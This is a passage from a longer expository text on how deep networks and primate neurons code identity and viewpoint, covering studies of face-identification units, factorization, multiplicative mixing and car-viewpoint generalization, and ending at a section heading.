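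The network has 101 layers. Its designers trained it to name 58,020 people in 5.7 million photographs, then removed the output layer and used the 512 units beneath it to describe any face. In their preprint *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested these units on 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. The preprint also gives the number of photographs as 22,357, but 22,248 is almost certainly right because it is the sum of the 9,592 photographs of women and 12,656 of men listed in both versions. The main results are the same in both versions.

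### Identifying people from a few random units

To find out how many units identification needs, the researchers drew random subsets of the layer, halving the size each time from 256 units down to two, with 50 subsets of each size. They took two sets of 5,562 photographs and compared every photograph in one set with every photograph in the other, which makes about 31 million pairs. For each pair they calculated how similar the two lists of activations were, using only the units in the subset:

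cosine similarity = (f₁ · f₂) / (‖f₁‖ ‖f₂‖).

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two lists. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the lists are at right angles.

If a subset identifies people well, two photographs of one person should be more similar than photographs of two different people. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how many same-person and different-person pairs would count as matches at each similarity threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random same-person pair is more similar than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

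The last column of the table expresses the AUC as the result of a search. Suppose a person's second photograph is mixed with one photograph of each of the other 3,530 people. The column gives the estimated average number of those strangers who would look more like the person than the correct photograph does.

| Units used | AUC | Strangers ranked above the correct photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 | few |
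| 16 | 0.95 | about 180 |
| 4 | 0.80 | about 710 |
| 2 | 0.72 | about 990 |

Sixteen units, 3% of the layer, are therefore very good at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, but they are far too few to pick one person out of thousands. With only two units, cosine similarity depends only on the ratio and signs of the two activations, which together give a single angle for each photograph, yet the AUC is still 0.72.

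If the network instead used a localist code, with each of its 512 units representing one person, a random 16 units would cover 3% of those people and leave the rest indistinguishable. The AUC would be about 0.52.

Parde and colleagues correlated the responses of every pair of units across the photographs. The correlations centred on zero, and 95% of them were between −0.17 and 0.17. This ruled out the possibility that random subsets do well because the units are near copies of each other. Different units supply mostly different cues to identity, which is why accuracy keeps rising as units are added.

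Predicting gender and viewpoint takes more units than predicting identity. For gender, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups. They trained it on all but 300 of the people, tested it on those 300, and repeated this until they had classified everyone. With all 512 units, it was right for 91.1% of the photographs, compared with 57% for always answering "male". Accuracy fell gradually as they used smaller subsets of the units.

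To test for viewpoint, the preprint used linear regression to predict yaw, the angle by which the head turns to the side. The average error was 7.35 degrees with all the units. It rose steeply with smaller subsets, and with 32 units the prediction was no better than chance. According to the preprint, accurate prediction required nearly half the layer's units.

These predictions cover only how far the head is turned, not in which direction, because the network processes each photograph together with its mirror image and averages the two lists of activations. A left profile and a right profile of a symmetrical face therefore give the same averages, and a unit that strongly preferred left profiles would appear to respond equally to both. Another program estimated the angles used as the true values, so some of the 7.35-degree error may come from that program.

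### How much of a unit's response depends on identity

Parde and colleagues next examined single units with an analysis of variance, the test that Wang and colleagues used to find identity-selective units in VGG-Face. They reported the result as a share of the unit's variation:

r² = (variation between group averages) / (total variation).

For identity, the groups are the 3,531 people, and each person's average is weighted by the number of photographs of them. If the unit gave the same activation to every photograph of a person and different activations to different people, r² would be 1.

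It would not be 0 for a unit that ignored identity, however. A person's average is calculated from a handful of photographs, so it partly reflects whatever was peculiar to those photographs. In the extreme case of a person with a single photograph, the average equals that photograph's activation and "explains" it completely. The expected value for a unit unrelated to the grouping is

chance level = (number of groups − 1) / (number of photographs − 1).

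For identity, the chance level is 3,530/22,247, or about 0.16. The preprint used more photographs, but the rounded figure is the same. Gender has two groups, and the researchers sorted viewpoint into five ranges of angle from frontal to profile, so both chance levels are close to zero.

| Property | Chance level | Mean r² | Range across units | Units with a reliable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
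| Identity | 0.16 | 0.691 | 0.657 to 0.761 | 100% |
| Gender | 0.00004 | 0.0045 | about 0 to 0.041 | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | about 0 to 0.018 | 54.7% |

After correction for chance, identity accounts for about 63% of an average unit's variation. This share varies little across units, so none specializes in identity, and even the least informative unit separates people well.

A unit at 63% is still poor at recognising people on its own. Its activations for two photographs of one person typically differ by about 60% as much as its activations for photographs of two different people. If the activations follow a bell curve, matching photographs by that unit's activation alone would give an AUC of only about 0.65. This is in line with the 0.72 for two units, and it shows how a layer can identify people almost perfectly even though no single unit comes close to doing so.

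The values in the table's three rows are not directly comparable. A person's gender is the same in every photograph, so the 0.0045 for gender is already part of the 0.691 for identity. Identity also divides the photographs into 3,531 groups, while gender divides them into two, and more groups can account for more variation. Dividing the people into two arbitrary groups would account for roughly 0.0002 of a unit's variation, so the effect of gender, though small, is about 20 times that of an arbitrary division.

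The counts in the last column are a little less reliable. Parde and colleagues say that 5% of units would pass the gender test by chance, but they had corrected their threshold for 512 tests, which should make even one false positive unlikely. However, the test wrongly treats photographs of the same person as independent evidence about gender, which could let several per cent of the units, or more, pass by chance. Neither problem comes close to explaining why 71.5% of units passed.

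The low figure for viewpoint also covers only changes that turning the head causes in the same way for everyone, because the analysis grouped photographs by angle regardless of who was in them. Suppose a unit responds to one person only from the front and just as strongly to another only from the side. Its average over the two people is the same at both angles, so the analysis finds no effect of viewpoint, although the unit is not view-tolerant for either person.

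Variation among photographs of the same person makes up about a third of a unit's total variation, and it includes the effects of lighting, expression and age as well as viewing angle. The angle could therefore account for anything from 0.2% to about a third of the total. A 2017 experiment by Parde and colleagues suggests that the smallest values in this range are too low. They compared frontal and three-quarter views in a face-recognition network and found that its top-layer units were neither consistently view-specific nor consistently view-independent.

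### How 0.2% per unit adds up to an angle

Units with an average r² of only 0.0020 for viewpoint can together predict the angle to within 7.35 degrees. If their activations were uncorrelated, a weighted sum could predict a share of the variation in viewpoint roughly equal to the sum of their separate shares. For 512 units, that is 512 × 0.0020, or about 1, which is all of the variation. For 256 units it is about half. For 32 units it is 0.06, which would reduce the typical error by only 3% and be hard to distinguish from guessing.

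This agrees well with what Parde and colleagues observed, but it is only a rough account. The same sum for gender is 2.3, which is impossible for uncorrelated units, so the information about gender in many units must partly overlap. That may be why small subsets of units preserve gender better than viewpoint.

### Separate directions in a layer of mixed units

In the toy layer, the difference C − D identifies the object regardless of view, although each unit's response depends on both. For the mug and the shoe, the sum C + D depends only on the view. It is 14 from the front or back and 4 from either side. On a graph with C on one axis and D on the other, the sum and the difference are perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes.

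Parde and colleagues looked for such directions with principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 unit axes with 512 new ones. The first component is the direction along which the photographs are most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The method loses no information because it only rotates the axes.

The components differed from each other far more than the units did. Identity had its largest r² in the first components, where the photographs vary most. Gender peaked in two places, at components 2 to 10 and 164 to 202, and viewpoint peaked at about 220 to 230. The researchers then tried to predict each property from 30 neighbouring components at a time. Predictions were most accurate with the earliest components for identity, and near their respective peaks for gender and viewpoint.

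The separation is partial. Identity generally had a larger r² than gender or viewpoint in both the components and the units, though part of identity's r² is the 0.16 expected by chance.

As a third check, the researchers measured how closely each component aligned with a direction for each property. Identity was mostly in the first 150 components, gender in those from 150 to 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. This is weaker evidence than the r² values and the predictions from 30 components, because here the definitions of the directions partly produce the order. The researchers used a person's average activations as that person's identity direction, and averages tend to be largest along components with a large spread. For viewpoint they used the regression weights, which have to be larger along components with a small spread to have the same effect on the prediction.

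Finally, they compared the components with the units themselves. If a unit specialised in viewpoint, its axis would point towards the viewpoint components and away from the others. Instead, each of the 512 units was about equally aligned with components of every kind. This also explains why identity dominates every unit. A unit's variance is

variance = λ₁cos²θ₁ + λ₂cos²θ₂ + … + λ₅₁₂cos²θ₅₁₂,

where λ₁ is the variance along the first component and θ₁ is the angle between that component and the unit's axis. When the angles are all similar, the components with the largest variance contribute most, and in this network those are the ones that carry identity. The unit is no less connected to the viewpoint directions, but the photographs differ less along them.

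A second network with a different architecture gave the same results for units and components, so the results do not depend on one particular set of weights. The finding that the components with the largest variance were best for identification in the face network is less general. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied four networks that recognise people by their whole bodies, two convolutional and two transformers. Linear methods again read out gender and yaw easily, but removing the components with the largest variance consistently improved identification. This may be because the features on which bodies vary most are shared by many people. Identity can evidently have its own directions even when those are not the directions with the largest variance.

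### What a recording of single units would miss

The layer codes identity across many units and also contains information about viewpoint. Parde and colleagues ask what a neurophysiologist would conclude from recording these units one at a time. Most units would seem tuned to identity, because they respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, so the neurophysiologist would mistake the distributed code for a set of units specialized for identity. None would seem tuned to viewpoint, so the neurophysiologist would naturally conclude that the layer had discarded it.

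If a unit's average responses to 3,531 people followed a bell curve, the unit would exceed the threshold that Wang and colleagues used for "encoding" a person for about 80 of them. That count underestimates how many people the unit helps to identify, because a low or middling response also rules people out. The unit therefore takes part in coding everyone, even though its response, averaged over people, barely changes with the viewing angle. These units have the first of the three properties combined in the phrase "a unit for this car", may have much of the second, and completely lack the third.

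The researchers call the identity code sparse because a few units predict identity well, and distributed because those units do so in combination. This is an unusual use of "sparse". In the usual terms, the code is distributed and each unit carries a lot of information. More usefully, they suggest that such labels should always name the property they describe, since identity, gender and viewpoint are spread over the same units to different extents.

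### Factorization and invariance

In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, Lindsey and Issa (2024) proposed a general measure of how well a layer keeps one property apart from others. They distinguish two ways of stopping viewpoint from interfering with identity. The layer can stop responding to viewpoint, which they call invariance, or it can respond to viewpoint along directions that identity does not use, which they call factorization. For viewpoint,

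invariance = 1 − (variance due to viewpoint) / (variance due to everything)

factorization = 1 − (variance due to viewpoint within the other properties' directions) / (variance due to viewpoint).

To find the directions for the other properties, they average the responses to each scene over all its viewpoints, which removes the effect of viewpoint. They then apply principal component analysis to the averages and keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance.

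Invariance and factorization differ greatly in the toy layer when measured on the mug, kettle and shoe. Unit A, the grandmother cell for the mug, has an invariance of 0.96 on its own. Its factorization is 0 because a single unit has only one direction, so even the small variation caused by viewpoint has to lie along it. Units C and D together have an invariance of 0.09 and a factorization of 1. Nearly all their variation comes from viewpoint, but viewpoint doesn't change C − D.

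Lindsey and Issa first applied these measures to recordings from macaques viewing 64 objects with varying positions, poses and backgrounds. Both factorization and invariance were higher in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than in V4, an intermediate one. The researchers then rotated the average responses to the objects in the recorded data, so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object already varied. This reduced factorization without changing invariance, and a classifier became much worse at identifying the object. The original accuracy therefore depended on how these directions were arranged, not only on how little the responses changed.

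The 4,000 images for artificial networks came from 100 scenes, with one property changed at a time: the background, the lighting, the object's pose or the camera's viewpoint. Changing the "viewpoint" meant only cropping the image differently. "Pose" covered changes of position and size as well as rotation in depth, which is the subject of most experiments on view tolerance.

Trained networks had higher factorization than an untrained network for background, lighting, pose and camera viewpoint. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and camera viewpoint. If this holds for rotation alone, networks do not generally learn to recognise objects from many sides by becoming invariant to viewpoint.

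Lindsey and Issa then compared each network with 12 datasets from macaques and humans, including recordings of neurons, brain scans and patterns of recognition errors. Networks with higher factorization tended to match these data better, for all four properties. Invariance to background and lighting also went with a better match, but invariance to pose and camera viewpoint did not, and in some cases the correlation was negative. Factorization helped predict the match even after they accounted for how well each network classified objects, and the results were similar when they compared only networks with the same architecture.

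This is good but indirect evidence that the brain keeps information about pose and viewpoint. The comparison across networks is a correlation, as Lindsey and Issa acknowledge, and whatever improves a network's match to the brain may raise factorization as a side effect. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the directions that best match the brain are those that networks with different designs share. Both findings could be true, since networks may converge on directions that correspond to separate properties of a scene.

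Factorization also doesn't show whether a code is localist. A layer would be perfectly factorized whether some units responded only to identity and others only to viewpoint, or every unit mixed the two as C and D do. Lindsey and Issa mention both possibilities, and a third in which separate brain regions handle separate properties, and say that single-neuron recordings will be needed to tell them apart.

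### Sums and products in single neurons

One such set of recordings concerns how a neuron combines identity with view. Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, compared two simple rules:

additive: response = (value for the object) + (value for the view)

multiplicative: response = (value for the object) × (value for the view).

Unit C in the toy layer is additive for the mug and the shoe, because its response to the mug is 2 higher from every side (8, 3, 8, 3 against 6, 1, 6, 1). A multiplicative unit might instead respond a third more to the mug from every side, with 8, 4, 8, 4 for the mug and 6, 3, 6, 3 for the shoe. Both kinds of unit respond more to the mug than to the shoe from every side, but their response to the mug still varies with the view.

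Ratan Murty and Arun recorded from IT neurons in two macaques while changing the size, position, rotation and viewpoint of objects and faces. They estimated each neuron's values from half of the trials and used them to predict its responses in the other half. The multiplicative rule predicted nearly everything that was repeatable in the responses, and the additive rule was almost as good. In the first experiment, when they used the same simple calculation for both rules' values, the product scored 1.10 and the sum 1.08 on a scale where 1 equals the neuron's own consistency. One rule was reliably better than the other for only 46 of the 307 neurons, and for 38 of those it was the multiplicative rule.

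The small difference could still matter across a population of neurons. When the researchers simulated noisy neurons that followed each rule, a classifier identified the object in 96% of cases from the multiplicative population and 87% from the additive one. It identified the size, position or view in 65% and 52% of cases, respectively.

They then used the same images to test a model of the first stage of visual cortex and a deep convolutional network trained to classify objects. The additive rule fitted the units of both better than the multiplicative rule did. In the deep network, both rules fitted better in later layers, so identity and view became easier to separate even though the units did not multiply them. One deep network from the mid-2010s is a small basis for a general contrast between brains and machines. Lindsey and Issa later compared many more networks, but they measured the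 directions in a whole layer and did not test whether the units add or multiply.

A network that adds is not necessarily worse at separating the two signals, as units C and D show. A weighted sum can separate them if the changes due to view lie along directions that the readout ignores, which is a property of the layer. Multiplication may suit noisy neurons with a limited range of firing rates better than it suits units that always give the same response to the same image.

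Neither rule fits every object. The multiplicative rule worked for objects that lose most of their visible features at the same angle, the way elongated objects do when seen end-on. It failed when the researchers included objects that lose most of theirs at two other angles. The rule uses a single value for each view, which makes sense only if turning affects all the objects similarly.

In the first experiment, 83 of 127 neurons responded to both the object and its size, position, rotation or view, while 23 responded reliably only to the object. The 23 were less selective, and a classifier using them identified the object in 22% of cases, compared with 43% for the other group and 10% for guessing. When objects only rotated in depth, the gap was smaller, 49% against 54%. Part of the difference may come from weak responses, which carry less information about the object and also make an effect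 of view harder to detect. Still, the results do not support the idea that IT cortex identifies objects mainly through cells whose responses do not depend on the view.

### The localist reply

A localist can fairly object that Parde and colleagues looked in the wrong layer. During training, the network had a unit for each of the 58,020 people in the training set, but the researchers removed those units before the experiment. The layer they studied has only one unit for every 113 of these people, so it could not have contained a localist code for all of them. The result shows that a distributed code works extremely well, but not that a network with more units in that layer would develop one.

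The familiarity objection also applies here, because Parde and colleagues did not compare people from the training set with strangers. Their results therefore cannot show whether a unit responds differently to someone the network has learned. They regard the long training as general experience with faces. To make particular faces familiar, they say, one would add a further step connecting the 512 units to new output units, one for each familiar person. On this account, a distributed code describes any face and a localist layer identifies the familiar ones, which is close to what Bowers proposes. The localist units would have a modest role, because the layer beneath them already makes different views of a face comparable, even for strangers.

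Something similar may happen in the human brain. *A neural computational framework for face processing* reports recordings from two regions. In the ventral temporal cortex, responses followed axes of facial features, as in the face cells that Chang and Tsao recorded. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded sparsely, to faces in a limited part of the space those axes define. These results support a sequence from a dense code for features to a sparse code for identity. But the medial temporal neurons are not grandmother cells, and neither are the VGG-Face units that prefer a region of face space.

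Earlier layers seem to behave differently, but not in a way that supports localist coding. Parde and colleagues cite Abudarham and Yovel (2020), who compared a network's responses to different views of the same faces, layer by layer. Early layers responded to the view, while later ones responded similarly to the same face from different angles, though less so the further apart the angles were. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AttriBE*, measured how much information about body shape and pose each layer carries in three transformers that recognise people by their bodies. With ordinary photographs, information about pose peaked in the middle layers, while information about body mass index, a fairly stable trait that can help to identify someone, grew towards the end. With infrared images, information about both kept increasing with depth. These studies measured whole layers, so they could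 have missed a few unusual units, but a unit that represents one person from every angle is unlikely to be found in a layer whose responses still change a great deal with the view.

The choice of axes is a more serious difficulty in interpreting these units. Rotating all 512 axes together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so the network would match faces equally well with a different set of units. Parde and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect any single unit to have a meaning of its own. Their argument is sound for a layer that is read only through similarities or weighted sums, but it does not necessarily hold for layers that set each unit's negative values to zero, because that operation depends on the choice of axes. Training can also favour meaningful axes. In a study cited by Lindsey and Issa, networks designed to separate the independent causes of an image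 had single units that responded much like individual neurons in macaque IT cortex.

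## Car models seen from new viewpoints

In the face experiments, nobody controlled which views of each person the network saw during training. With rendered cars, researchers can leave one view of one car out of the training set and test the network on it. Madan, Henry and colleagues did this in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), and measured selectivity and view invariance in the same units. Networks whose units combined the two properties were better at recognising cars from unseen views. The experiment does not establish that those units caused the better recognition, and a later study that trained networks to be more invariant gives only moderate support for that explanation.

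### A grid of cars and views

For their main dataset, Biased-Cars, Madan and colleagues rendered 15,000 images of five car models, including a Ford Thunderbird and a Mitsubishi Lancer, on the streets of a simulated city. Paint, lighting, background and distance vary, and pedestrians or street furniture hide parts of some cars. The viewing angle spans 90 degrees, from the front of the car to its side, and the researchers divided this range into five bins of 18 degrees. The 25 combinations of model and bin form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each view.

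Each car model has one shape, so telling the models apart is close to telling identities apart. The researchers also used iLab-2M, which contains two million photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They chose six kinds of vehicle (buses, cars, helicopters, monster trucks, planes and tanks), each photographed from six directions. Each kind includes several toys, so the iLab results are about categories.

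The researchers held out one combination from every row and every column of the grid for testing, five of the 25 for the cars and six of the 36 for the toys. They then built training sets from different numbers of the remaining combinations, always with the same number of views for each object. They kept the number of training images at 3,400 for the cars and 70,000 for the toys, so a training set with ten car combinations has 340 images of each and one with 20 has 170. Any improvement therefore comes from variety, not from extra images.

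Every view in the test also appears in training, but with other car models. This makes the test easier in one way, because the network has already learned what cars look like from each view. It also makes the test harder, because the network can learn to use the view as a clue to the model. With ten combinations of model and view in training, each view appears with only two of the five models, so the clue is strong. Even with 20, each view appears with four models and the missing one is always the right answer in the test, so a network that relies on the clue will rule it out.

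*Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of such a shortcut in a network trained to identify 388 people. The researchers applied a transformation, such as blurring, to the training photographs of only some of the people. When they did this for very few people, the network identified those few almost perfectly in transformed photographs, but it mostly mistook transformed photographs of everyone else for one of them. It had apparently learned that a blurred face belonged to one of the people it had seen blurred.

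### Three scores for one unit

To score a unit, Madan and colleagues average its activations over all the images in each cell of the grid. The unit's preferred model is the one with the highest average across views. If a is that average and b is the average over all the cells of the other models, the scores are

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest cell − lowest cell in the preferred model's row)

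specialization = √(selectivity × invariance).

Selectivity is calculated with the CCMAS formula, applied to cell averages. Invariance is 1 if the unit responds equally to its preferred car from every side. Specialization depends on the product of selectivity and invariance, so it is high only if both are high.

Consider two units, P and Q, tested on three car models from three views.

| Car model | P, front | P, oblique | P, side | Q, front | Q, oblique | Q, side |
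|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For unit P, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so its selectivity is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. Its invariance is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8, and its specialization is √0.48, or 0.69. For unit Q, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so its selectivity is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Its invariance is only 1 − (1.0 − 0.1) = 0.1, which reduces its specialization to 0.26. Unit Q is more selective than unit P, but when the cars are seen from the side, it responds to its preferred car no more than to the others. Unit B in the toy layer has the same weakness.

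Before calculating the scores, Madan and colleagues also rescale each unit's grid so that its lowest cell is 0 and its highest is 1. Both units then have a selectivity of 1, because all the cells for other cars become 0. P has an invariance of 0.71 and a specialization of 0.85, while Q scores 0 on both. Because of the rescaling, the scores do not reflect how large a unit's preference is compared with its overall activity.

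The researchers calculate the same scores for views by swapping rows and columns. A unit can then be selective for the side view, for example, and invariant to the car model. They call a unit a category unit if it is more selective for a car model than for a view, and a viewpoint unit otherwise. A unit's specialization is its score for car models if it is a category unit, and its score for views if it is a viewpoint unit.

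### Varied training and separate networks

Madan and colleagues trained networks to classify both the object and the view. In the shared version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the two tasks used the same convolutional layers, followed by separate fully connected layers. In the other version, each task had its own network.

Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on the held-out ones. It slightly lowered accuracy on new images of the trained combinations, probably because the same number of images had to cover more kinds of view. Separate networks did much better than shared ones on held-out combinations, but testing only on trained combinations would not have revealed this advantage, because shared networks did equally well or slightly better on those.

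The study plots these accuracies without listing them, and the main plots combine the two tasks into one number, √(object accuracy × view accuracy). *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for a similar test in which the network had to name only the object. The test used ten car models rendered from ten directions around the full circle. Median accuracy on unseen combinations was 25.4% when training included two views of each model, 66.9% with five views and 75.9% with nine. Guessing would give 10%. On six kinds of iLab toy, ResNet-18 with one adjusted setting reached 65%, 79% and 93% when training included two, three and five of the six views. The toy figures may be slightly high because they come from a single run that the team used to choose settings.

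Madan and colleagues tested whether variety helps only because a larger set of training views is more likely to include one close to the held-out view. They began with the training views nearest to the held-out ones and then added more distant ones, and accuracy still rose. A pair of separate networks with one eighth as many units as the widest shared network still did much better, so the advantage of separate networks was not due to size. Both results also held for four other convolutional architectures.

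The researchers suggest that sharing layers hurts performance because each shared layer has to preserve information about both the car model and the view, whereas a separate network can discard whatever its own task does not need. Results from networks that split partway up support this explanation, since accuracy on held-out combinations fell as the two tasks shared more layers.

The specialization of the median unit in the last convolutional layer followed the same pattern. It rose as training became more varied and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Specialization also increased from layer to layer. The networks differed much more in invariance than in selectivity, so the better networks differed from the others mainly in how well their units tolerated changes of view.

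This seems to conflict with Lindsey and Issa's finding that training usually made networks less invariant to an object's pose. But Lindsey and Issa compared trained networks with an untrained one and measured whole layers. Madan and colleagues compared trained networks with each other and considered only each unit's response to its preferred object. Units can become more tolerant in this sense while the layer's overall response still varies a good deal with the view.

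In the shared networks, about half the units in the last convolutional layer were category units and half were viewpoint units. In the separate networks, every unit in the object network was a category unit and every unit in the view network was a viewpoint unit. The even split depended on how heavily each task was weighted in training, which suggests that the tasks compete for units.

The split alone is weak evidence that units specialize, because the rule assigns every unit to one group or the other, however small the difference between its two selectivity scores. The layer would divide roughly in half even if every unit mixed model and view about equally. The specialization scores are more informative, and they were lower in shared networks.

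### Why the scores and the accuracy rise together

Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They varied the training set and the architecture, and both specialization and accuracy changed. More varied training might, for example, improve the features in early layers, which could raise accuracy and make later units more tolerant without the tolerance causing the higher accuracy.

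Part of the correlation also comes from the way they calculate invariance. The grid covers all the combinations, including the held-out ones. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for the four trained views of its preferred car, and 0 for the held-out view because the network mistakes the car for another model. Its invariance is then 0. If the network had recognised the car and the unit had stayed at 1, its invariance would have been 1. One failed view can change the score this much because the formula uses only the highest and lowest cells. In a layer so close to the output, a mistake about the car is very likely to show up in the activations of the units that prefer it, so invariance and accuracy partly measure the same failure. A more independent test would be to calculate each unit's invariance from the trained views alone and check whether it predicts accuracy on the held-out ones.

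Averages also hide how much a unit's responses to different cars overlap. Suppose that, whatever the view, a unit is fully active for eight of every ten images of its preferred car and two of every ten images of any other car, and silent for the rest. Its cell averages are 0.8 and 0.2. After the stretching these become 1 and 0, and the unit gets a perfect score on all three measures. Yet it would fail Gale and colleagues' localist test, because some images of other cars activate it as strongly as images of its preferred car do. The images in Biased-Cars differ in lighting, background and how much of the car is hidden, so some overlap of this kind is likely.

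A low score can also mislead, because a layer can support perfect recognition from any view without a single category unit. In the toy layer, units C and D together identify every object from every side, but by these formulas both are viewpoint units, with a specialization of 0.55. Each would get only 0.24 if scored for its preferred object instead. Madan and colleagues accept that networks might generalise in ways their scores do not capture.

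With only five car models, ResNet-18 could easily dedicate some filters to each. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters, more than 100 per model, whereas Parde and colleagues' face network had one unit for every 113 people in its training set. A localist code for five cars would therefore be little evidence of how the network would code thousands of objects.

The scores measure selectivity and view tolerance, but a unit with a high score may still respond to more than one model. A unit that is fully active for two of the five models from every side, and inactive for the other three, has a selectivity of 0.6 and a specialization of 0.77. The problem gets worse with more objects, because the formula averages over all the models the unit does not prefer. Among 1,000 models, a unit fully active for ten of them would have a specialization of 0.99. A unit could also score highly by responding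 to a sloping roof that only one of the five cars has. Plaut and McClelland raised the same objection about the monkey cell tested on 27 faces.

### Training networks to be more invariant

Changing a network's invariance and then measuring its accuracy would be a stronger test than comparing networks that happen to differ in both. One of Madan and colleagues' control experiments comes close, though it concerns position, not rotation. They placed handwritten digits in nine positions and held out some combinations of digit and position. ResNet-18 normally ends with a pooling step that combines each filter's outputs across the image, so the result depends little on where the digit is. Without this step, the network's recognition of digits in positions where it had not seen them fell to baseline. Invariance to position was therefore essential in this task. But the network's designers had built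 this invariance in, and ResNet-18 has no comparable step that pools over the different sides of a car.

Sakai and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, tried to increase invariance through training. They added a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

Here x and x′ are two training images of the same object, g contains the 512 activations in the last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the one DeepID2+ used for two photographs of the same person. Training still excluded the held-out combinations.

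They compared this penalty with training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 and with adjusting how quickly batch normalization updates its running averages, neither of which aims at invariance. They tested each method in 12 settings, using four datasets with three levels of variety each, and compared each result with an ordinary ResNet-18. They scored each network with Madan and colleagues' measure of specialization for objects, but used only the highest-scoring fifth of the units, because a network might need only some of its units to be specialized.

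| Method | Accuracy on unseen combinations rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose where the score rose | Accuracy rose where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Adjusted batch normalization | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

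The first row is the best evidence that invariance helps. The penalty raised the score in most settings, and whenever it did, accuracy also rose. The bottom row is less convincing. If changes in score and accuracy were unrelated, an association at least this strong would occur about 8% of the time, even treating the 36 comparisons as independent, which they are not. The researchers say the score rises before accuracy does, but they compared average results across networks and did not track which rose first during training.

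The gains were also uneven. In a separate comparison using a different architecture and the ten rendered cars, the penalty raised median accuracy from 25.4% to 30.9% with the least varied training set, from 66.9% to 69.8% with the intermediate set and from 75.9% to 79.9% with the most varied. Individual runs differed far more. With the intermediate set, they ranged from 40.6% to 71.1% without the penalty and from 25.5% to 74.1% with it. Longer training raised accuracy more than the penalty did at all three levels of variety. It also produced the largest gain in the main experiment, 22.2 points, but there it raised the specialization score in only half the settings. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than specialization, or at least something this score doesn't measure.

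The penalty acts on the distance between whole patterns of activity, so even a consistent benefit from it would not show that single units matter. If that distance fell to zero, every unit and every combination of units would be invariant, and either kind of invariance could improve accuracy.

The rotation argument about Parde and colleagues' face network also applies to this layer. If this layer's activations were rotated and the next layer's weights changed to undo the rotation, the network would give the same answers, but most of the new units would be much less selective and their specialization would fall. Recognition from new views therefore cannot require specialized units in this layer, although training apparently often produces them.

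Zaidi and colleagues avoided the problem with averages by comparing each unit's response to an image with its response to a transformed copy of the same image:

invariance = 1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

Here f(x) is the unit's activation for the original image and f(T(x)) is its activation for the transformed copy. They averaged this over only the images that activated the unit, because a unit that responds to neither version is trivially invariant. They tested 12 transformations in an AlexNet trained on faces and four of them in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

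Even networks whose units had little invariance could recognise transformed images of categories they had seen transformed in training. For categories they had not seen transformed, accuracy rose with invariance. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021) reports a similar contrast between trained and untrained orientations. A network that has seen every view of a car may therefore learn each view separately and have less need for units that tolerate rotation.

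The benefit was smallest for rotation. When Zaidi and colleagues turned the photographs by 90 or 180 degrees, training on more people in rotated photographs improved recognition of the remaining people by only a few percentage points. Transfer was much better for blur and changes of colour. Turning a photograph moves all the parts of a face but hides none of them, so the experiment did not test rotation in depth, which might be harder.

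They also silenced units, choosing a different set for each image. Silencing the units that were active for an image, which made up 10% to 20% of the total, reduced accuracy to a very low level. Silencing all the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because the researchers had set the threshold for "active" to keep the loss about that small. Recognition therefore depended on a small set of units for each image. The experiment did not compare invariant units with equally active units that were less invariant. In a network trained on Biased-Cars, such a comparison would directly test Madan and colleagues' explanation. If it is right, silencing the most specialised units for the Thunderbird should impair its recognition from the held-out view more than silencing equally active but less invariant ones.

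## Aircraft in orientations never seen in training

Madan and colleagues' experiment used only five cars, rotated through only 90 degrees around one axis. Cooper, Harari and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used 50 objects in every possible orientation. They first posted *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* in 2021 and published a revised version in 2025. Their networks saw some objects from all sides and the others from only a few, and were then tested on those others in new orientations. Recognition improved as the networks saw more objects from all sides, but mostly for views that look like a familiar view rotated in the plane of the picture, like a photograph turned on a table. Cooper and colleagues suggest that units tuned to features shared by several objects allow view tolerance to transfer from one object to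 another.

### Fifty objects, some seen from only a few sides

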